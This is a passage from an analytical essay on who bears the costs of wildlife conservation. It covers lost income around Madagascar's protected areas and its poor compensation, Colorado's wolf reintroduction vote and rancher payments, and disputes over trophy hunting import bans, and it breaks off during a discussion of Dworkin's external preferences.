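Here $C$ is the single sum, $a$ is the yearly equivalent, and $r$ is the discount rate, the rate at which future money loses value compared with money today. The $2,375 is equivalent to $40 a year at a discount rate near zero, $77 at 2.5% and $125 at 5%. The researchers estimated that households with median incomes lost 27% to 84% of their annual income. Dividing the yearly equivalents by the median household income of $233 a year gives a different range, 17% to 54%, because households with median incomes do not necessarily have median losses. The dollar loss did not vary with wealth, so the poorest households lost the largest share.

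The 50% loss in the reserve example falls within that range. The true percentages are probably somewhat lower, because the income figures leave out wild foods and other forest products that families gather for their own use.

### What the families received

The World Bank helped fund the protected area, and its rules, known as social safeguards, require compensation for people who lose income to a project. In 2010 an official assessment identified 2,500 eligible households around the corridor and estimated the typical loss at about $120 a year. From 2014, some of these households received small development projects, such as beekeeping, livestock or better farming methods. The plan allowed one-time support worth $100 to $170 per household.

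Two years later, Poudyal and colleagues asked all 62 recipients at one study site how much cash they would have accepted instead of their project. The average answer was $79. For most households, the project covered less than 5% of the loss, and the best-compensated recovered about 45%.

| Around the Ankeniheny-Zahamena Corridor | Per household |
|---|---|
| Median local loss, as a single sum | $2,375 |
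| Planned spending on compensation, once | $100–170 |
| Average value of the compensation to recipients | $79 |
| Value of avoided carbon emissions over ten years | about $11,000 |

The researchers estimated local losses across the whole area at $13–15 million, planned compensation at no more than $425,000, and the value of the avoided carbon emissions at $110 million. Full compensation would therefore have cost at least 30 times the planned amount, but less than a seventh of the value of the avoided emissions.

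### Ranomafana before and after the park

Most researchers start work after a park exists and have to guess how people lived before. Ferraro (2002), in *The local costs of establishing protected areas in low-income nations*, used data he collected around Ranomafana, in south-eastern Madagascar, in the months before the government created a national park there in 1991. About 490 households in 17 villages answered a questionnaire about their farming and what they took from the forest. Ferraro projected the income they would have earned from the forest over 60 years if it had stayed open, and subtracted the value of labour and other inputs.

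The total loss was $3.37 million, or $39 a year for the average household. The averages for the four zones around the park ranged from $19 to $70 a year. The total varied from $1.39 million at a 10% discount rate to $5.87 million at 3%. If incomes were similar to those in another rainforest area further north, the average loss was about 14% of household income.

That is well below the estimates for the corridor, but Ferraro counted only the extra loss from replacing the limited protection of Ranomafana's existing permit system with a total ban. He also left out effects on health, social life and exposure to risk because he could not put a price on them.

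Foreign donors and the Malagasy government together committed about $3.9 million, more than the whole estimated loss, to a project meant to protect the park and help its neighbours. Ferraro cites an estimate by Joseph Peters, a former consultant to the project, that less than 2% of the budget reached rural residents. Two per cent is about $3 for each of the 26,000 people who lived around the park. About 55% of the budget went to overheads in the United States and to foreign consultants.

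### Who gains at each distance

*Economic incentives for rain forest conservation across scales* (Kremen et al., 2000) compared the value of conservation with that of logging and farming in another part of Madagascar, separately for local people, the country and the world. Conservation was worth more to local people and the world, but logging was worth more to the country. The local gain included forest goods such as food, medicine and building materials, worth more than $1 million a year to the 8,000 households near Masoala National Park, according to Stanford News Service's *Stanford study supports novel rainforest protection plan* (2000). The government had nearly given up the park in favour of a logging company before conservationists and diplomats pressured it.

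Hockley and Razafindralambo (2006) did a similar exercise in their cost–benefit analysis of a forest corridor that includes Ranomafana. They had no money for new fieldwork, so they applied the results of earlier studies. They also found a large global gain, but their local result had the opposite sign.

| Net effect of conservation | Local people | Madagascar | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kremen and colleagues | Gain | Loss | Gain |
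| Hockley and Razafindralambo | Loss of about $1,400 per household at the forest edge | Close to zero | Gain of about $330 million |

The disagreement probably comes partly from differences in what people are still allowed to do in the forest. Households near Masoala benefit from a standing forest if they can keep gathering from it. Hockley and Razafindralambo assumed that people would have to stop clearing land for crops entirely, and they treated clearing as a customary right that people would lose. Their estimates also have very wide ranges, from $196 to $2,610 per household locally and from $22 million to $642 million globally.

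In the $330 million figure, every dollar has the same weight, whoever receives it. Hockley and Razafindralambo concluded that conserving the forest would probably reduce global welfare unless some of the gains reached local people and the Malagasy nation. A project with a large surplus in dollars can therefore do more harm than good when losses to poor people are given more weight.

Other tropical countries seem to follow a similar pattern. Balmford and Whitten (2003), in *Who should pay for tropical conservation*, separate the active costs of conservation, such as guards and land purchases, from passive costs, such as land that people can no longer clear for farming and crops that wild animals eat. Governments and donors pay most of the active costs, which were about $750 million a year for reserves in developing countries. Local people bear most of the passive costs, which one high estimate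 put at more than $5 billion a year. The largest benefits are existence value, the option of using nature later, and services such as carbon storage. Many of these benefits go to richer people far away.

Tourism often brings in less local income than its supporters hope. Balmford and Whitten cite a study of Royal Chitwan National Park in Nepal, where only 6% of nearby households earned anything from the 50,000 to 100,000 people who visited each year. At Komodo National Park in Indonesia, neighbouring villages received 0.2% of what tourists spent. Balmford and Whitten conclude that each group should pay for additional conservation roughly in proportion to what it gains, which would mean large transfers from rich countries to poor ones.

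### Parks that seem to help their neighbours

Romanello, Rakotohary and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Assessing the impact of wildlife conservation areas on human well-being* that studies often report less poverty around protected areas than in similar unprotected places, and they cite work on Costa Rica, Thailand and Bolivia. In Madagascar, Rasolofoson and colleagues (2017) found that community forest management, a milder policy than a strict park, had no effect on people's economic well-being.

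Governments often put parks in remote places with poor soil, where people would have been poor anyway, so poverty beside a park does not prove that the park caused it. Comparing each protected place with a similar unprotected one partly corrects for this.

A park that brings a road and a few hotels may lower a district's poverty rate while leaving the households that used to clear forest much worse off. Studies of average poverty and studies of lost farmland may both be right, because they measure different things. A government deciding whom to compensate needs the information on lost farmland.

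In 2023, Romanello and colleagues surveyed 594 households in seven communities beside Kirindy Mitea National Park, on Madagascar's west coast. Most households disagreed that the park had improved their income (83%) or their overall well-being (82%), although the researchers had predicted that people would see the park as good for them. Opinions about health were a little better, with 28% agreeing that the park had helped. People mentioned fresh air, medicinal plants and the forest's role in bringing rain. A few could afford food and school fees because they had found jobs at the park.

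Many respondents described evictions and the loss of farmland. But someone who disagrees that a park has helped may not think it has done harm, and the survey had no comparison group. In these communities, 86% of households lived on less than $2.15 a day, compared with about 80% of people nationally, and the park may have had little to do with the difference.

The researchers also asked each household to name the five things that mattered most to its well-being. Support for protecting wildlife was broad, but only 1% of households named the forest or the environment. People near the park may well value the forest's existence, as distant endorsers do, but they have more urgent needs.

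### How reliable are the local estimates?

Many estimates of these local losses, like those of the distant values, rely on what people say in surveys. Villagers have a reason to exaggerate their losses if they hope for compensation, and to understate how much they depend on illegal clearing if they fear punishment for it.

Around Mantadia National Park, also in eastern Madagascar, researchers used two methods to estimate the park's cost to the same 351 households. Kramer reports in *Slowing Tropical Forest Biodiversity Losses* that they first calculated lost income from farming and gathering at $91 per household a year. They then asked how many baskets of rice would leave each family as well off as before the park, and the average answer was worth $108. The two figures are reassuringly close, although the first also relied on what the families said about their work. But Ferraro cites a lower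 willingness-to-accept estimate from the same research, an average of $50 a year with a margin of error from $10 to $90.

To test their method, Poudyal and colleagues interviewed 25 respondents again the day after the choice experiment and found that they had thought about the long term and made sensible trade-offs. Families beside the older parks, who had lived with restrictions for years, reported higher costs than those beside the new one, which suggests that respondents with little experience of restrictions were not simply imagining the worst.

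A more serious doubt is that the experiment measured the cost of a strictly enforced ban, but enforcement at the two sites beside the new protected area was weak or very weak. Some families there were probably still clearing land, at the risk of going to prison, so their actual losses up to that point may have been much smaller than $2,375.

The cost to local people also depends on how long the lost income would have lasted. Balmford and Whitten note that some destructive uses of nature would soon have ended anyway because they destroy what they depend on. Many conservationists believe this about swidden farming, since cleared soil loses its fertility. Poudyal and colleagues reply that families at their sites have farmed the same land this way for well over a century.

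Even allowing for these doubts, the compensation scheme was inadequate. If every household had exaggerated its loss tenfold, the median loss would still be about $240, more than the $170 that the most generous version of the plan allowed.

### Can distant endorsers pay?

On paper, the people who gain from conservation can easily compensate those who lose, because the gains are many times the losses in the corridor, in Hockley and Razafindralambo's global accounts and in the reserve example. Some economists would approve a policy because the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do, but a payment that is never made doesn't help a herder feed a family. The $110 million in avoided carbon emissions is a reduction in damage around the world, so nobody holds it as cash. To turn it into income for local people, a government or donor has to collect money from those who gain and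 deliver it to those who lose.

Since 1996, Sweden has paid the Sámi, an Indigenous people who herd reindeer in the north, for live carnivores on their herding communities' land. Wolverines and lynx prey on the herds, and Zabel and Holm-Müller (2008) found in a survey that herders lost nearly 20% of their reindeer to carnivores each year. Inspectors certify each litter of wolverines or lynx on a community's land, and the community receives a fixed sum. Many other compensation schemes, such as Colorado's for wolf damage, pay for dead livestock instead.

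From 2002, Sweden paid reindeer-herding communities 200,000 kronor (about €30,000) for each wolverine litter. Officials set the amount to cover at least the damage wolverines do, according to the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences (SLU, 2010). Herders who protect their reindeer well keep both the animals and the payment, but a herder who kills a female wolverine may lose the community its money. Each of the 51 communities decides how to divide the payment between individual owners and shared costs. Zabel, Bostedt and Engel (2013) studied how they make that decision in *Performance Payments for Groups*. The division matters because a payment to a group may not reach the members who lost most.

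Persson, Rauset and Chapron (2015), in *Paying for an endangered predator leads to population recovery*, found that wolverine numbers grew by 4% a year between 1996 and 2011. The yearly risk of illegal killing was 21% for adult males but only 8% for females, which produce the litters. Persson and colleagues concluded that the payments had been instrumental in the recovery. The difference between the sexes fits that explanation well but doesn't prove it, because there was no comparison area and males might be in more danger for other reasons, such as travelling further.

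The scheme has done less well at compensating the herders. Swedish law requires the payment to rise each year with actual costs. SLU's *Crisis for Sweden's celebrated model for coexistence between carnivores and reindeer herders* (2026) reports that the payment stayed at 200,000 kronor for two decades. The 2023/24 budget added 25,000 kronor, which did not make up for the rise in costs. The herders bore the difference, even though Sweden is a rich country with an established scheme.

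*Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of a simpler arrangement in 121 villages in western Uganda. In 60 of them, chosen at random, households that owned forest could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings per hectare each year for two years if they left it standing. The trial covered 1,099 landowners, and its partners included the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, according to J-PAL's *Testing the Effectiveness of Payments for Ecosystem Services to Enhance Conservation*.

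Satellite images showed that tree cover fell by 4.2% in the villages with payments and 9.1% in those without. Because the villages were selected at random, the payments very likely caused the difference. Jayachandran and colleagues found no sign that owners had cut trees on nearby land instead. Mongabay (2017), an environmental news site, quotes Jayachandran as saying that the delayed carbon emissions were worth more than twice what the programme cost.

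Unlike the families around the Malagasy parks, the Ugandan owners could refuse the offer. An owner who signs up presumably expects to gain, so a voluntary offer gives some protection against underpayment. It does not protect people who gather wood or food in someone else's forest. The trial's main measure was trees, so its headline result is more about what buyers got for their money than how sellers fared. The researchers valued the emissions as delayed, not prevented, so the benefit depends partly on what owners do after the payments stop.

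### Why compensation falls short

Officials often fail to identify the people whom conservation harms. Poudyal and colleagues estimated that at least 5,521 households around the corridor had lost enough to deserve compensation, more than twice the 2,500 on the official list. At the end of 2015, 1,012 of those 2,500 were still waiting for it. One study site received nothing, though losses there were at least as high as at the site that received compensation.

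The households that received help tended to live in places that were easier to reach and to have higher social and political standing in their villages, and they were not the ones that needed it most. Researchers call it elite capture when well-placed people take benefits meant for a whole community. Checking each family's losses is expensive and gives local leaders influence over who qualifies. Paying everyone near the forest would miss fewer people, but some of the money would go to households that had lost nothing.

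Local people also lose out because of when and how they are compensated. The corridor received temporary protection in 2006, and the first compensation projects began eight years later. A single project can't replace income that a family would have earned every year for decades. When compensation is paid in kind, the recipient also bears the risk that it fails. Near Kirindy Mitea, one person recalled receiving peanut seeds in a drought year, when the ground was too dry to grow them. Wells installed for the villages produced salty water.

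Cash avoids some of these problems, and Kramer notes that it is easier to direct to particular people than a school or clinic. But he warns that it may create dependence, and that the promise of compensation can attract newcomers to the edge of a park, which puts more pressure on the forest. Officials who fear false claims may tighten the rules, and then more people with genuine losses will fail to qualify.

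The law also often works against local claims. Madagascar treats forest as state land, and people who live inside a protected area cannot register their plots, so a government can argue that a family has lost nothing it owned. Poudyal and colleagues want the state to recognise customary rights, partly because legal owners can bargain for a better price. A right to refuse the park would give local people even more power.

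Some losses have no obvious price. Around Ranomafana, 67% of households collected crayfish, an important source of protein in a poor diet. Villagers also depended on neighbours for help in hard times, and Ferraro expected growing scarcity to strain those relationships. One man near Kirindy Mitea said his father "became sad after he left the forest".

Farming and gathering in the forest also protected families against disaster. Swidden plots contain several crops that ripen at different times, and cyclones damage them less than they damage irrigated rice fields. When a harvest failed, people could gather food in the forest or sell what they found there. A yearly payment equal to the average value of those goods would still leave a family worse off after a cyclone, when it needed the forest most.

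## What happened when distant publics decided about wildlife?

In Madagascar, officials and foreign donors decided which forests to protect, but in Colorado voters themselves ordered the state to bring back wolves. Some European politicians, under pressure from campaigners, have moved to stop hunters from bringing home the horns and skins of African animals. In the disputes over wolves and hunting trophies, most supporters of the measures live far from the wildlife.

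### Colorado's wolves, from survey to ballot

A government-sponsored eradication campaign had rid Colorado of wolves by the 1940s. In November 2020, voters approved Proposition 114, a citizen-initiated ballot measure that required Colorado Parks and Wildlife to start reintroducing gray wolves by the end of 2023. The wolves would go to the Western Slope, the mountainous side of the state, where about 14% of Coloradans live. About 83% live on the Front Range, the string of cities east of the mountains that includes Denver.

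Surveys had suggested an easy win.

| Date | Method | In favour of reintroduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Mail survey | 70.8% |
| 2001 | Phone survey | 66.0% |
| August 2019 | Online survey | 84.0% |
| November 2020 | Statewide vote | 50.9% |

*Public perspectives and media reporting of wolf reintroduction in Colorado* (2020) describes the 2019 survey. A commercial firm recruited 734 adults from its online panels without telling them the topic, and the researchers weighted the answers to match the population of each region. When asked how they would vote if they had the chance, 84.9% of people on the Front Range and 79.8% on the Western Slope said they would vote for reintroduction. Even among people who identified strongly as ranchers, 69.5% were in favour. Going by these figures, distant and local people in Colorado hardly disagreed.

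The real vote was different. A study led by Mark Ditmer, summarised by Colorado State University, analysed the results by precinct. Support for wolves rose steeply with support for Joe Biden in the presidential election held the same day. It was also higher in younger and more urban precincts, and lower in areas with many elk hunters. Support tended to be lower on the Western Slope and in the precincts closest to where people had recently detected wolves.

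Gabehart (2025), in *Conservation in conflict*, describes the vote as split almost exclusively along rural–urban lines. That description fits counties better than individual voters. If turnout was similar everywhere, voters outside the Front Range supplied at most about 35% of the no votes, even if all of them voted no. At least the other 65% must have come from Front Range residents, who were no more likely to meet a wolf than their neighbours who voted yes. Ranchers with cattle in wolf country were a tiny share of both the yes and no votes, so the closeness of the result is almost no guide to how much they stood to lose.

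### What the fall in support can show

The fall from 84% to 50.9% does not prove that easily given approval disappears when a decision becomes real.

Voting for wolves cost people almost nothing, as did telling a survey firm that they would. According to the Denver Gazette's *Colorado on the hook for $1 million in costs*, the programme was originally estimated to cost $800,000 a year, about 14 cents per resident. The fall in support between survey and vote therefore can't measure hypothetical bias, because hardly anyone had to pay anything in either case.

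There were also fifteen months of debate between the survey and the vote. Rebecca Niemiec led a second study of the result, which surveyed residents after the election. According to Colorado State University, it found that online survey methods had overstated support and that opinion had also changed. Opponents' campaigns may have caused the change, along with news coverage that gave more space to arguments against wolves than for them. Some people voted no because a few wolves had already arrived from the north, probably from Wyoming, and reintroduction seemed unnecessary, so their votes did not necessarily mean they had turned against wolves.

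These figures don't show how much of the 33-point fall came from a poor sample and how much from changed minds. The older mail and phone surveys also came out 15 to 20 points above the vote, so the online panel is probably not the whole explanation, although opinion could have changed over two decades. The 2019 question offered only "for" and "against", so the researchers could not count undecided people as "against".

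To separate the causes, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they heard from both sides. Still, the Colorado case shows that approval measured before anyone has argued against a proposal can be a bad guide to approval afterwards. People who rate an AI system's answers usually give only this early kind of approval, since they rarely hear from anyone who would lose. The later figure isn't necessarily better, though, because a campaign can frighten people about wolves as easily as it can inform them about ranching.

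### What yes-voters said they would pay

Hoag, Burkhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic wins and losses from reintroducing wolves in Colorado*, tried to put a dollar value on the approval. They gave more than 400 adults a choice experiment, the same kind of survey that Poudyal and colleagues used in Madagascar. Each person chose eight times between two wolf programmes and the status quo. The programmes differed in the number of wolves, livestock losses to wolves, compensation for ranchers, help with the cost of preventing attacks, the number of problem wolves the government would shoot, whether wolf hunting was allowed, and a yearly contribution of up to $200 per household.

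People who had voted yes would pay an average of about $27 a year for a population of 200 wolves, or $31 million a year across all yes-voting households. They would pay about $72 more to compensate ranchers in full, both for livestock that wolves killed and for indirect losses such as fewer pregnancies and lower weights. That adds $84 million, for a total of $115 million. Hoag and colleagues divided this total by an assumed $2 million of government spending and got about $57.50 of benefit for every dollar of cost.

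The ratio is much less solid than it looks. Hoag and colleagues say the true cost is unknown, because ranchers also spend money on prevention and lose income without compensation. The $115 million in benefits counts only people who voted yes. *Willingness to pay for reintroducing wolves in a divided voting base* (2023), the journal version, reports that people who voted no would have to be paid to accept wolves, but the $115 million subtracts nothing for them. If the average no-voting household disliked 200 wolves as much as the average yes-voting household liked them, the $31 million would shrink to about $1.1 million.

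The payment in the survey was also voluntary, so Carson's warning about charity surveys applies. Some later events give an idea of how far to trust the answers.

| Colorado wolves | Dollars a year |
|---|---|
| Stated value of 200 wolves to yes-voting households | $31 million |
| Stated value to the same households of compensating ranchers | $84 million |
| Compensation for losses in 2025 | about $1 million |
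| State's regular allocation for compensation | $350,000 |
| Income from a wildlife licence plate that helps to pay for conflict prevention | $1.8 million |

On these figures, yes-voters were willing to pay about 80 times what compensation has cost so far. There are now far fewer than 200 wolves, but even if costs rose in proportion as the population grew to 200, the stated amount would be more than ten times too high. People seem more likely to have been expressing general approval of compensation than estimating what ranchers needed. Licence plates have actually raised $1.8 million, less than 2% of the $115 million. That is only a minimum for what wolves are worth to people, because many who care about them will never have thought of buying a plate.

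About 90% of the estimated benefits go to the Front Range and 5.4% to the Western Slope, where almost all the costs fall. Hoag and colleagues calculated that less than 2% of the benefits would be enough to double the government's planned spending. The winners could therefore easily compensate the losers, as they could in Madagascar. In Colorado, the law that created the losses also required the state to pay for them.

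### What wolves have cost ranchers

The agency released ten wolves from Oregon in December 2023 and 15 from British Columbia in January 2025. By the spring of 2026 Colorado had at least 32. Wallace (2026), in *CPW report shows Colorado wolf population growing*, cites state figures showing that wolves killed or injured 19 cattle, 23 sheep and a working dog in the year to March 2026. Hoag and colleagues' choice experiment had described losses of 15 cows and 18 sheep a year as low. Colorado had already exceeded that level with about a sixth of the 200 wolves the experiment asked about.

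These losses are very small statewide but large for the families concerned. Colorado Parks and Wildlife's *CPW concludes lethal removal efforts for uncollared gray wolf in Routt County* (2026) links a single wolf to ten attacks involving 22 sheep. Ross's *Colorado wildlife officers kill another wolf* (2026) reports that Adam VanValkenburg, a Jackson County rancher, spends more than 30 hours a week trying to keep wolves off his cattle by non-lethal means. His trouble started before the releases, with a pair of wolves that had walked in from Wyoming, so the vote did not cause all of it.

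The Aspen Times' *Colorado Parks and Wildlife approves, denies first wolf damage claims from 2025* (2026) reports that the state paid 13 ranchers about $608,000 in 2024–25. In March 2026 it approved over $700,000 for six ranchers, an average of more than $115,000 each. By then, the total for 2025 was already twice the yearly allocation, with more claims to come. The agency covered the rest from other funds, which makes Colorado a much better payer than the scheme around the Malagasy corridor.

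Most of the money is for indirect losses. In the year to March 2026, the state approved more than $709,000 for missing livestock, lower conception rates and lower weights, while confirmed attacks accounted for about $43,000. No other western state with wolves pays for indirect losses in this way. To claim for them, a rancher must first have a confirmed attack, and then show from past records that the herd did worse after wolves arrived.

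Drought or disease can also make cattle thin. In February 2026, 19 wildlife groups petitioned the agency to make ranchers rule out such causes and to reduce payments to those who do nothing to prevent attacks. The Colorado Cattlemen's Association replied that its members were already using non-lethal methods and still losing animals. If the petition succeeds, ranchers will bear more of the burden of proof, and compensation will probably fall even if their losses stay the same.

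The Denver Gazette puts the programme's projected cost above $10 million for the first six years, about twice the original estimate voters were given. The state's voter guide did warn, however, that spending would depend on the details.

### A second vote on predators

In November 2024, Coloradans voted on Proposition 127, which would have banned the hunting and trapping of mountain lions and other wild cats. It lost by nearly 11 percentage points, winning only six of the state's 64 counties, according to CPR News' *Opponents and supporters say wolves were on voters' minds* (2024). Seven counties that had voted to reintroduce wolves voted against the ban.

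Both campaigns attributed the ban's defeat to wolves. Dan Gates, who led the opposition, said that months of news about wolves attacking livestock had put voters off. Samantha Miller, who managed the campaign for the ban, said the handling of the wolves had been a "tragedy" and had bred distrust. But this explanation suited them both, because it allowed Gates to claim that voters had learned to trust wildlife managers and Miller to claim that her own proposal was not at fault. State senator Dylan Roberts gave a different explanation, telling The Colorado Sun (2024) that rural opponents had been much better funded and organised than in the wolf campaign. Supporters of the ban still raised more money than its opponents, so spending alone doesn't explain the defeat.

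During the campaign, supporters often cited a study suggesting that 88% of Coloradans opposed hunting with packs of hounds. The gap between survey and ballot is even wider here than for wolves, but the two results are not directly comparable because a person can oppose hunting with hounds and still vote against ending all hunting of wild cats.

The harm to hunters was mostly not financial. Justin Angelovich, president of a group of hound hunters, said it was miserable to know that "your way of life" was "on the line on a ballot measure". A compensation fund could not easily have made up for that, and his vote counted the same as everyone else's.

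Local opinion also varied. In Jackson and Grand counties, where wolves had been killing livestock, 90% and 76% of voters opposed the ban. Pitkin County, on the Western Slope, voted to reintroduce wolves in 2020, and its ranchers have since lost animals to them. The people harmed by a wildlife policy can be a minority in their own county as well as in the state.

### Who controls the wolves now

By late 2026 neither side had what it wanted. In September, state officers killed three yearling wolves in three days after repeated attacks on livestock. The Center for Biological Diversity objected that nobody had confirmed which animals in one of the packs were responsible (*Colorado Announces Killing of Third Yearling Wolf in Three Days*, 2026). On 30 September, Colorado Parks and Wildlife temporarily suspended its directive on wolves that attack repeatedly (*CPW addresses current gray wolf survival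 rates*, 2026). Only 61% of adult wolves had survived the year to March.

*Colorado wildlife officials say they'll stop killing wolves that attack livestock* (Turner and O'Toole, 2026), a story from the local radio station KUNC, presents the change as an end to the killing. *A Welcome Shift in Colorado's Lethal Wolf Removal Policy* (Flores, 2026) describes it as a move to case-by-case decisions. Flores writes for the Endangered Species Coalition, which wants a complete moratorium. The cattlemen want officers to shoot wolves as soon as attacks reach the official threshold.

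The statewide majority also has less control than it seemed to have in 2020. The federal government has told Colorado that it may take new wolves only from a region covering six western states, and five of those states have refused to supply any. The state budget for 2026–27 forbids the agency to spend taxpayers' money on acquiring more. Focal News' *Montrose County Approves Scaled-Back Ordinance Restricting Wolf Releases* reports that in November 2026 the county, on the Western Slope, approved an ordinance asserting its own authority over wildlife releases, after dropping a planned fine of $1,000 a day.

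Public opinion has not simply swung towards hunters either. On 3 November 2026, Colorado voters rejected Amendment 83, a change to the state constitution that hunting interests supported. It needed 55% of the vote and received less than half, according to *Colorado Voters Reject Amendment 83* (Culbertson, 2026), a press release from its opponents.

### Trophy hunting and import bans

Politicians in France and Britain can decide whether hunters may bring home the animals they shoot in southern Africa. The people who live among the lions and elephants there have no vote in either country, unlike Colorado's ranchers, who could vote on Proposition 114.

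A trophy hunter pays to kill a particular animal and keeps part of it, such as the horns. An import ban doesn't change African law, but fewer foreigners may pay to hunt if they can't take the trophy home. France has introduced a ban, and campaigners want one in the United Kingdom. The Jane Goodall Institute's *JGI joins a historic global coalition to abolish trophy hunting* describes an appeal to the United Nations from hundreds of celebrities, as well as wildlife experts, former presidents and African community leaders. Such appeals show that many people object to trophy hunting, but not how many or what any of them would give up to replace the income from hunting.

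That income is the main argument on the other side. In Namibia, rural communities can form conservancies, which have legal rights to manage wildlife on their land and earn money from it. Symonds-Mayes argues in *Securing rural livelihoods* (2026) that hunting brings conservancies millions and pays for jobs, infrastructure and conservation. Pohamba Shifeta, a former Namibian tourism minister, says European restrictions threaten rural livelihoods and the recovery of wildlife (Smit, 2026, *EU trophy ban puts Namibia’s wildlife gains at risk*).

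Botswana has about 130,000 elephants, which trample crops and sometimes kill people. In 2024 its then-president, Mokgweetsi Masisi, told the German newspaper Bild that stricter import rules would impoverish his people, and offered to send Germany 20,000 elephants so that Germans could try living with them. The offer was a stunt with a serious point, since the German public could approve of elephants without living beside them.

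### What the 2026 review counted

Hayley Clements, a researcher at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, had noticed that people on both sides of the trophy hunting debate tended to base their arguments on single places. She read through more than 1,000 papers and found 89 that assessed how trophy hunting affects nature or people in sub-Saharan Africa. Her review appeared in *Conservation Letters* in September. Of the outcomes documented in the 89 papers, 65% were positive, 26% negative and 9% ambiguous (Bega, 2026, *Trophy hunting study finds positive outcomes*).

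The hunting magazine Outdoor Life used a more favorable figure, for habitat alone, in the headline of Krebs's *'Trophy' Hunting Boosts Habitat Conservation in Africa 92 Percent of the Time* (2026). If 92% of the habitat outcomes were positive but only 65% of all outcomes were, the outcomes for people and animals, taken together, must have been positive less than 65% of the time. Hunting can keep land wild, because the animals need somewhere to live, without helping the people who live there as much.

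The percentages are shares of documented outcomes and don't measure how much anyone gained or lost, so a well that serves a village could count the same as the eviction of that village. The 89 papers covered 13 countries, although 23 allow trophy hunting, and researchers may prefer to work where programmes are stable and well run. Despite these limits, the review is good evidence that trophy hunting often helps, though it is weak evidence for its effect in any particular place.

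Results varied sharply depending on who controlled the wildlife and the revenue. Hart, in *Animals for Trophy Hunting*, warns of elite capture where governance fails. A European importer or voter can't tell from the trophy who had control, and a blanket ban treats a conservancy that chose to sell hunts the same as a concession that officials imposed on a village.

An older review covered recreational hunting worldwide. Its researchers wrote in The Conversation in 2021 that the evidence for either side was still thin, and that studies often counted the revenue from hunting without tracing its effects. Hunters' total spending in a district doesn't show how much of the money, if any, reached herders there.

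### What 652 Maasai villagers said

On 3 November 2026 the Maasai International Solidarity Alliance (MISA) presented a plan for tourism in northern Tanzania in Geneva. The plan calls for a complete ban on trophy hunting in Tanzania and import bans abroad. Wild beim Wild's *Maasai demand ban on trophy hunting in Tanzania* (2026) reports that the plan is based on conversations with 652 people from 24 villages.

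The organisers had already taken a side. Wild beim Wild is a Swiss campaign against hunting. The alliance behind the consultation consists of faith-based organisations, human rights groups, aid agencies and researchers, according to CIDSE's *Solidarity with the Maasai People of Tanzania* (2024). CIDSE lists eight members, including Misereor, Welthaus Graz and CIDSE itself, and none is a Maasai organisation. The alliance's main aim is to end human rights violations against the Maasai, according to the Maryknoll Office for Global Concerns' *The Maasai International Solidarity Alliance (MISA)*. The alliance's earlier statement, *A Masaai Conservation Mission*, had already named trophy hunting as a threat to life on the land. An alliance with a settled view therefore chose whom to visit and what to ask. People may also have told the visitors what they thought the visitors wanted to hear.

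The answers still deserve to be taken seriously, because the Maasai have specific reasons to object to hunting. Amnesty International's *Business as Usual in Bloodied Land?* reports that the district council allocated Loliondo, where Maasai herders graze their cattle, to tourism businesses as a hunting concession, and that the authorities have created conservation areas on Maasai land without consulting the Maasai. Residents of a Namibian conservancy can sell a hunt and keep some of the money, whereas in Loliondo, by this account, outsiders hunt on land that herders are losing. A Namibian villager who supports hunting and a Maasai herder who opposes it may both want control over their own land.

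### Who speaks for local people?

Everyone in the trophy dispute claims to have local people on their side. Shifeta and Masisi spoke as politicians, and a government that earns fees from hunting has its own interests. Symonds-Mayes cites a hunting association's warning that an import ban would put conservation funding at risk, but a ban would also threaten the business of the association's members. She wrote that opinion piece with Clements, who led the review. Greenpeace Africa's *Tanzania Govt* asks the public to sign a petition against evictions and against hunting on Maasai land, so the dispute now includes distant people on both sides, some trying to protect the herders and others the wildlife.

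In Tanzania, two presidential commissions endorsed a plan in 2026 to move Maasai communities out of the Ngorongoro Conservation Area. The government calls the relocations voluntary and necessary to prevent environmental damage, according to CIVICUS's *The government should recognise the Maasai as conservationists rather than a threat* (2026). MISA says the term "voluntary relocation" disguises displacement. A national government can also be a distant party, and there is no reason to assume it speaks for every group within its borders.

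All of these claims have some value as evidence, but some are easier to check. A conservancy that sells hunts when it could refuse hunters has shown a preference by its actions. A consultation is more convincing if the organisers had no stake in the answer, chose participants at random, let them answer privately and published the objections. By that standard, neither a minister's statement nor the Maasai consultation comes close to establishing what most local people want.

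The answer also depends on what people think would replace hunting. Daily Maverick (2025) reports on a study of communities near South Africa's Kruger National Park, where private reserves sell hunts. The study challenged the idea that these communities prefer to earn money from hunting, but accepted that hunting brings in some income, which somebody would have to replace. The Maasai plan combines a ban with a different kind of tourism. A villager could support a ban that comes with new jobs but oppose one that doesn't, such as an import ban by itself.

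## Should approval from afar count at all?

When a European government bans the import of hunting trophies, the ban affects villagers in Namibia but not most of the voters who wanted it. Some philosophers and economists would leave those voters' wishes out of the decision. Without distant approval, the reserve example would have only the local loss of $500,000, and the reserve would fail the test.

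### Dworkin's swimming pool

In a 1976 New York Review of Books essay on race and university admissions, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that such wishes should not count. The University of Texas law school had rejected a black applicant in 1945 because state law allowed it to admit only whites. Dworkin thought it plausible that most Texans then preferred segregation, even allowing for how strongly others opposed it. He wanted to explain why that preference still could not justify the policy.

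Dworkin separates external preferences, about what other people get, from personal ones, about a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities. He imagines a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a theatre. Suppose 40 residents want to swim, 45 want to see plays, and 15 would use neither but admire athletes. The theatre wins by 45 to 40 if only personal preferences count, but the pool wins by 55 to 45 if the admirers' preferences count too. Dworkin calls this double counting, because the swimmers benefit from their admirers' preferences as well as their own.

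Another legal philosopher, H. L. A. Hart, replied that each admirer has only one vote, and that ignoring that vote would be undercounting. Hart seems right about the arithmetic, and Dworkin later said that the phrase "double counting" only summarized his argument. Dworkin's deeper objection is that a person's chances come to depend on the "respect or affection" others have for his way of life. A distant household might support a reserve partly because it disapproves of people who burn forest to grow rice, and the farmers would then lose land because of what strangers think of them.

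A wish for a forest to survive doesn't clearly fit either of Dworkin's categories, personal and external preferences. It doesn't seem personal, because the household will never use the forest, but it doesn't seem external either, because a forest isn't another person and the wish gives nobody a second vote. Researchers could try to separate concern for the forest from a wish to restrict its neighbours by describing the same forest to two groups and telling only one that a thousand families would have to stop clearing land. If people would pay $2 even for a forest with no neighbours, that $2 reflects concern for the forest. Anything extra they would pay to stop the families is an external preference. Dworkin warned, however, that personal and external preferences can be so entangled in one person's mind that no test will separate them.

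### Harsanyi and malice

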